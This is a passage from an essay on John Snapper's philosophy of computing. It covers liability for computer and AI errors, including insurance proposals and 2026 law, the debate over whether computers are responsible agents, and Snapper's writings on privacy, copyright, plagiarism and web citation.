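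That seems fairer than making her answer for everything, especially since she may have had little chance to check the advice. Haviland, in *'The Machine Made Me Do It!'*, notes that decision-support systems can restrict doctors to the options their builders included, and that doctors can seldom see how the systems reach their conclusions. A doctor who can shift part of the liability to the machine may defer to it too easily. Snapper would presumably reply that appropriate use includes overruling a program when there is good reason to, so the doctor's own share of the liability has to be large enough to make her consider doing so.

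Medical practice has mostly kept responsibility with people. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (2022) explains that the law requires clinicians to use their own judgment whether or not they have a decision-support system. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for newer systems that can write to medical records or start clinical tasks, in which a licensed clinician or another designated person remains the decision-maker of record. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) would hold developers liable for tools that work autonomously and clinicians liable for tools that only assist them. It concludes that strict liability, distributed more widely, would be best. Snapper wanted something close to this in 1998, but with the computer as one of the liable parties.

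### Agents, parts of agents and quasi-responsibility

Deborah Johnson, who edited an anthology with Snapper in 1985, later rejected the idea that computers are independent moral agents. In *Computer Systems* (2006), she sets out five conditions for an action that we can judge morally. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act; must do something outwardly; and must do it because of those internal states. The behavior must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions but fail the first, because an intention to act comes from a kind of freedom that they lack.

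Johnson does not conclude that computers are morally neutral. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the designer made the mine explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She treats the designer, the device and the user as acting together. She takes the same view of a program that learns, even if its designer and user cannot predict what it will do. In her view, they have taken a risk by releasing something they do not fully understand.

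Snapper had already denied that computers are morally responsible, so Johnson's argument mainly challenges Snapper's treatment of the computer as a separate party. If the three act together, it is artificial to attribute one error to the computer alone. But courts routinely divide liability for joint actions, and they assign shares to companies as well as people. Snapper could accept Johnson's account of what happened and still think it useful to assign the computer a separate share of the liability.

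Bernd Stahl takes a similar approach in *Responsible Computers?* (2006), printed directly after Johnson's article. He argues that we hold people responsible for social purposes, especially to deter bad behavior. Conditions such as rationality and emotion matter, on his view, because threats do not work on things that lack them. He therefore asks whether holding computers responsible would do any good, and leaves aside whether they are persons. He calls the result "quasi-responsibility" to avoid claiming that computers are responsible simply because it would be useful if they were.

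Stahl's example is a planning system for a multinational company, so complicated that nobody can trace its decisions back to particular people. Society could attach moral blame or financial liability to the system itself, or could "sentence it to death" by banning its use. The consequences would still reach managers, shareholders and developers. Stahl cites Bechtel but not Snapper, although Snapper's proposal is closer to his own. Snapper had a clearer idea of how the sanction would reach people, which was through the premium, and he kept moral blame out of his proposal.

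Stahl admits that he has not settled whether the computer is the hardware, the software or some combination. Snapper's plan has the same problem. If 100 hospitals use the dosing program, an injured patient might be suing the program as a whole or only one of 100 copies. If each hospital adjusts its own copy, a single premium makes the careful hospitals pay for the careless ones. Separate premiums would be fairer, but each insurer would have very few claims from which to judge the risk.

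### The law in 2026

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, has not adopted Snapper's proposal. Nguyen and colleagues write that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate a victim. In the discrimination cases it covers, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between a system's developers and the organizations that deploy it, according to their part in the harm.

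Britain has come closer to Snapper's plan with its law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to anyone injured. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The vehicle is not liable, but the injured person has one obvious party to claim from, which was much of the attraction of Snapper's plan.

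Jurors may still want to blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. At first the jurors could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. If a juror moves 20 percentage points of fault from the AI to a victim who has lost $100,000, the victim can receive $20,000 less under the ordinary rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault. The researchers suggest allowing victims to recover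 all the compensation they are owed from any careless deployer or user. Under Snapper's proposal for insured computers, jurors could instead leave the fault with the AI, and its insurer would pay.

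## Books and essays on information, privacy and credit, 1985 to 1999

The anthology that Snapper compiled with Deborah Johnson also covers liability for computer errors. *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers* (Johnson and Snapper, 1985) groups its readings under five headings: codes of conduct, responsibility, privacy and security, power, and software as property. The book is 363 pages long, about three times the length of the textbook Johnson published the same year.

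David Weinberger, later known for his books about the internet, was a philosophy professor when he used the anthology to teach an introductory computer science course in 1986. He went back to it in 2020 and wrote in *Computer Ethics 1985*, on Joho the Blog, that he was first struck that ethics had then meant codes of conduct. Six of the eight readings in the opening part are codes from computing associations. In the other two, John Ladd called the search for a code of professional ethics "an intellectual and moral confusion," and Fay Sawyier, whose donation had helped start IIT's ethics center, discussed what professional societies should do about ethics.

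Most of the readings on responsibility deal with liability, but the philosopher James Moor asked whether there are decisions computers should not make. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had argued that computers should not make decisions about human life because they are alien to it. Moor took the objection seriously but gave a practical answer. Before letting a computer decide, people should ask how anyone has shown that it is competent, and why, given their goals and values, it is a better choice than a person. Weinberger thinks we are still asking these questions. But they do not settle Snapper's question. A diagnostic program that is right more often than doctors might pass Moor's test, and someone would still have to compensate the patients it misdiagnosed.

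Four of the seven readings on privacy and security are general introductions to privacy. Weinberger infers from this that people discussed the subject less in those days, but Johnson, in her foreword to Himma and Tavani, recalls a number of major studies of privacy, including Westin and Baker's *Data Banks in a Free Society* (1972). The editors may have thought that students needed an introduction.

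The part on property includes the appeals court's ruling in Apple v. Franklin (1983). Franklin had copied Apple's operating system code line by line for its Ace computer, including an Apple engineer's name embedded in the code. Franklin admitted the copying but argued that copyright did not cover operating systems. The court disagreed, reasoning that Apple was claiming the instructions it had written, not the method they carried out. Snapper had made roughly the same distinction in 1981, when he accepted copyright in a program's text as long as the algorithm stayed free. The case seemed very old to Weinberger, although Google and Oracle were arguing a related question before the Supreme Court that same year.

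Mitcham (1995), in *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, called the 1985 anthology an important first collection of readings. It was out of print by then, and he thought a forthcoming anthology by Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum had effectively superseded it. The new book was to have 67 articles, with separate sections on computer crime and hackers, on risk, and on "the connected society." Codes of conduct, which had a whole part to themselves in the 1985 anthology, were to share a section with liability and professional responsibility.

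Johnson also wrote about ownership in "Should Computer Programs Be Owned?", which comes directly before Snapper's paper on computer errors in the 1985 special issue of *Metaphilosophy*. Her title refers to whole programs, whereas Snapper's 1981 answer depended on which part of a program someone wanted to own.

In the winter of 1985, Snapper published a four-page piece on managing computer technology. It has the same title as the 1982 proceedings of a business ethics conference and is probably a review of them. Johnson contributed a paper on education and ethical responsibility, and other speakers covered privacy and the bias of computer technology.

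### Computer break-ins and scientific property

Snapper's main essay on privacy is "On Whether a Misuse of Computer Technology Is a Violation of Personal Privacy," a chapter in Gould's collection about computer networks, *The Information Web* (1989). Kehoe (1991) does not name Snapper in *Review of The Information Web*, but one topic he lists is almost certainly the subject of this chapter: whether breaking into medical records violates a patient's personal privacy, or whether the technology somehow separates the two acts, legally and morally.

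Misuse of a computer and violation of privacy can occur separately. A person who breaks into a hospital's computer only to use its processing power has misused the machine without learning anything about the patients. A receptionist who opens a neighbor's file to book an appointment and later gossips about what she read has violated the neighbor's privacy, even though she used the computer as the hospital intended.

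An intruder who copies a thousand records and never reads them is harder to classify. A court could handle this case as Snapper had proposed in 1981 to handle software espionage, and punish the break-in without deciding whether the patients had lost any privacy. The patients might still want to know, because the answer could affect whether the hospital owes them anything.

In the same year Rutgers University Press published *Owning Scientific and Technical Information*, which Snapper edited with Vivian Weil. The book probably grew out of a conference on trade secrecy and patents in science that IIT's ethics center held in 1985. The notes on contributors in Himma and Tavani list Snapper as an associate of the center, so he had a closer connection with it than its current list of people suggests.

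The collection opens with Dreyfuss's *General Overview of the Intellectual Property System* (1989), a survey of American law. Other contributors discussed newer kinds of property, including plant varieties, microorganisms, body parts and software, and asked how ownership affects research. Charles Weiner wrote about the history of patents in universities, and A.J. Lemin asked whether patents on microorganisms threaten openness. Arthur Kuflik and Michael Davis wrote about the moral basis of intellectual property, and Gerald Dworkin wrote a commentary. Snapper edited the collection with Weil but did not contribute a chapter.

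Duncan Davidson's chapter concerns the BIOS of the IBM PC, which is a good test of Snapper's views on copyright. The BIOS was the built-in program that started the computer and connected other software to the keyboard, screen and disks. Companies that wanted to sell compatible machines in the 1980s could not simply copy it, as Franklin had copied Apple's code. Some had engineers study the BIOS and write a description of what it did. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then used the description to write a new program that did the same job.

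Copyright allowed this, as Snapper thought it should. But the description had to leave out all or most of how IBM's program worked, because the companies wanted to be able to prove in court that they had copied nothing. Their programmers therefore had to work out many of the steps themselves. In practice, fear of a lawsuit may have given IBM's algorithms some of the protection that Snapper thought copyright should never give.

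### Two different wrongs

Snapper wrote further essays on intellectual property in 1990, 1992 and 1995. In "On the Web, Plagiarism Matters More than Copyright Piracy" (1999), he turned from who owns information to who gets credit for it. He defines piracy as infringing a copyright and plagiarism as failing to give credit. He argues that the Web has made piracy less important and plagiarism more important, and that people who confuse the two cannot see this change.

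In a student paper on plagiarism, Jones (2005) reports two of Snapper's examples. In one, someone who copies a nineteenth-century poet and passes the poems off as her own is a plagiarist but not a pirate. Suppose she copies Longfellow's "The Tide Rises, the Tide Falls," from 1880. The copyright expired long ago, so she can print the poem without permission as long as she puts Longfellow's name on it. Paying a fee would not make up for leaving his name off.

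The other example is an editor who prepares a volume of modern poetry and neglects to get permission for one of the poems. If he prints the poet's name above it, he has not plagiarized, because readers know who wrote it. He has still infringed the copyright, and he must pay for a license or take the poem out.

Plagiarism and copyright violation are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. A student who pastes a page from a recent website into an essay without mentioning the source has probably committed both. Marshall and Garry cite Snapper on this point in *How well do students really understand plagiarism?* They classified fifteen scenarios as plagiarism, copyright violation, both or neither, and gave them to 181 first-year students in New Zealand. They counted seven of the scenarios as plagiarism, and five of those also as copyright violations.

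In the remaining two cases, which are not much like the Longfellow case, one student hands in her own old essay for a second course and another sells an essay to a website that supplies other students. Marshall and Garry say that a lecturer who publishes a solution without crediting the student who helped find it commits neither wrong. This looks like plagiarism on Snapper's definition, since the lecturer has failed to give credit.

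The students' answers also show some confusion. Ninety-four percent recognized that copying words without acknowledgment is plagiarism, but 17 percent thought that copying words *with* acknowledgment is plagiarism too. A long acknowledged quotation might infringe a copyright, but it still gives credit to the source.

### Cheaper publishing and the purpose of copyright

Snapper bases his argument about piracy on the view that copyright policy is meant to protect publishers' opportunity to profit from their investments. Publishing on the Web costs less than printing, so publishers have less to recover and need less protection.

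Suppose a company spends $200,000 on writing and editing a textbook and $15 a copy on printing and shipping. If it expects 10,000 buyers, it risks $350,000 and has to charge $35 a copy to break even. On the Web the company risks less, as Snapper says. Ignoring the small cost of running a site, it risks $200,000 and can break even at $20 a copy.

But a pirate never had to pay for the writing. In print, he could undercut the publisher by up to $20 a copy, but he had to spend $15 on each book and find a way to sell it. On the Web, he can give the textbook away at almost no cost. The publisher has less invested than before but faces far more competition from copies, so it may need more protection.

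The argument works much better for scholarly articles. A professor usually writes them as part of her job, and the journal pays neither her nor the reviewers. The publisher spends most of its money on editing, production and distribution. If those costs fall, the professor loses little when people copy her article freely, and she may gain readers.

It also matters whether Snapper is right about the purpose of copyright. The US Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to authors, not publishers, to promote progress. Publishers may have lobbied for copyright and earned much of the money from it, but their profits are at most a means to that end. In a chapter of Himma and Tavani, Adam Moore discusses three justifications for intellectual property: it protects an author's personality, rewards labor, or benefits society. Only the last depends directly on the cost of publishing. If a novelist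 owns her book because she worked on it for five years, her claim is the same after the publisher puts it on a website. Moore concludes that some moral claims to intellectual works are strong enough to justify legal protection.

Snapper could accept that authors matter and still argue for weaker copyright, since cheap publishing lets authors sell directly to readers. But he would have to show that authors could earn enough to keep writing, which is harder than showing that printing costs have fallen.

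### Citing a page that changes

Snapper holds that scholarly standards of citation assure readers that they can verify information and trace it to its source. The Web makes this harder because its pages change. Suppose a writer reports in March that a drug trial had 40 patients, using a figure from a hospital's website. If the hospital changes the figure to 60 in June, a reader who checks in July cannot tell whether the writer made a mistake. If the writer gave the address and the date of her visit, the reader can at least ask the hospital or look for an archived copy. Without a citation, the reader may never learn where the 40 came from. A library's copy of a printed report would still have the old figure, so even a careless reference to it might be enough for the reader to check.

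Web publication also makes some tracing easier. A reader can paste a suspicious sentence into a search engine and find the original in seconds, which was impossible with printed books. But a search does little to trace a borrowed idea, and if several websites carry the same sentence, it may not show who wrote it first.

Snapper's argument has a gap, because he describes plagiarism both as a failure to give credit and as a failure to follow scholarly standards for citation, and these are not quite the same. A writer who names the hospital but forgets the date has not claimed credit for its figures. She has made them hard to check, which is a worse fault when pages can change, but few people would call her a plagiarist. Snapper shows that careful citation matters more on the Web, but it is less clear that taking credit for another person's work also matters more there.

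Bouville (2008), in *Plagiarism*, insists on a similar distinction. He criticizes a writer who treats a missing page number as evidence of plagiarism, and he considers copying words much less serious than copying ideas. Snapper had also argued that leaving out citations deprives readers of one of the best ways to find more on a topic. Bouville replies that this obviously applies to ideas but not to mere words. He sees little for a reader to trace when a physicist copies a few background sentences that contain nothing original.

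Bouville proposes asking what would have happened if the author had cited everything properly. The person who copied Longfellow would have had to admit she wrote none of the poem, and so would have lost her claim to it. The physicist would have added a reference or quotation marks, and the paper would have been about as good as before. So her copying is clearly wrong, while his should have little effect on how anyone treats the paper.

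This is a sensible way to judge how serious a case is, but Bouville dismisses the reader's interests too quickly. Background sentences often contain facts. If the physicist copies a sentence that gives the wrong melting point for an alloy, a reader who finds the same number in both papers may think it has been confirmed. With a citation, she would have known that the second number came from the first paper. Snapper's concern with verification therefore applies to some copied wording even when no idea was stolen.

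### Using copyright against plagiarists

Snapper's article reached students through Spinello and Tavani's anthology *Readings in CyberEthics*, and he returned to the subject in a 2008 chapter, "The Matter of Plagiarism: What, Why, and If." People who deal with plagiarism on the Web have a practical reason to resist his advice on copyright. In Plagiarism Today's *The Role of Copyright in Fighting Plagiarism*, a writer who had dealt with 700 plagiarists of his own work, and well over 1,000 counting his work for others, says he thinks many of them, perhaps most, would not have stopped without copyright law. Plagiarists rarely claim works as famous as Beethoven's Fifth. They usually copy from lesser-known sources, much of which are recent enough to be under copyright.

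Under a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can notify the company hosting a copy, which will normally remove it to avoid liability. An author who complains only that someone left out her name often has no comparable remedy. If Congress had reduced copyright protection because publishing was cheap, it might have removed the most useful remedy for failure to credit authors, a wrong that Snapper thought was growing.

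Copyright has also hindered efforts to catch plagiarists. Jones describes Turnitin, which compares students' essays with web pages and a database of earlier essays. By 2001 the database held more than 100,000 papers. Lawyers argued that the company was infringing students' copyrights because it kept each essay in full. The University of California at Berkeley, where the technology began, decided not to subscribe for the same reason. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use.

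Creative Commons, founded two years after Snapper's article, offers authors something close to the balance he wanted. Under most of its licenses, anyone may copy a work for free if they credit the author. But the condition is enforceable because the author still holds the copyright. If a blogger reposts a licensed photograph without naming the photographer, the photographer can treat the copy as an infringement.
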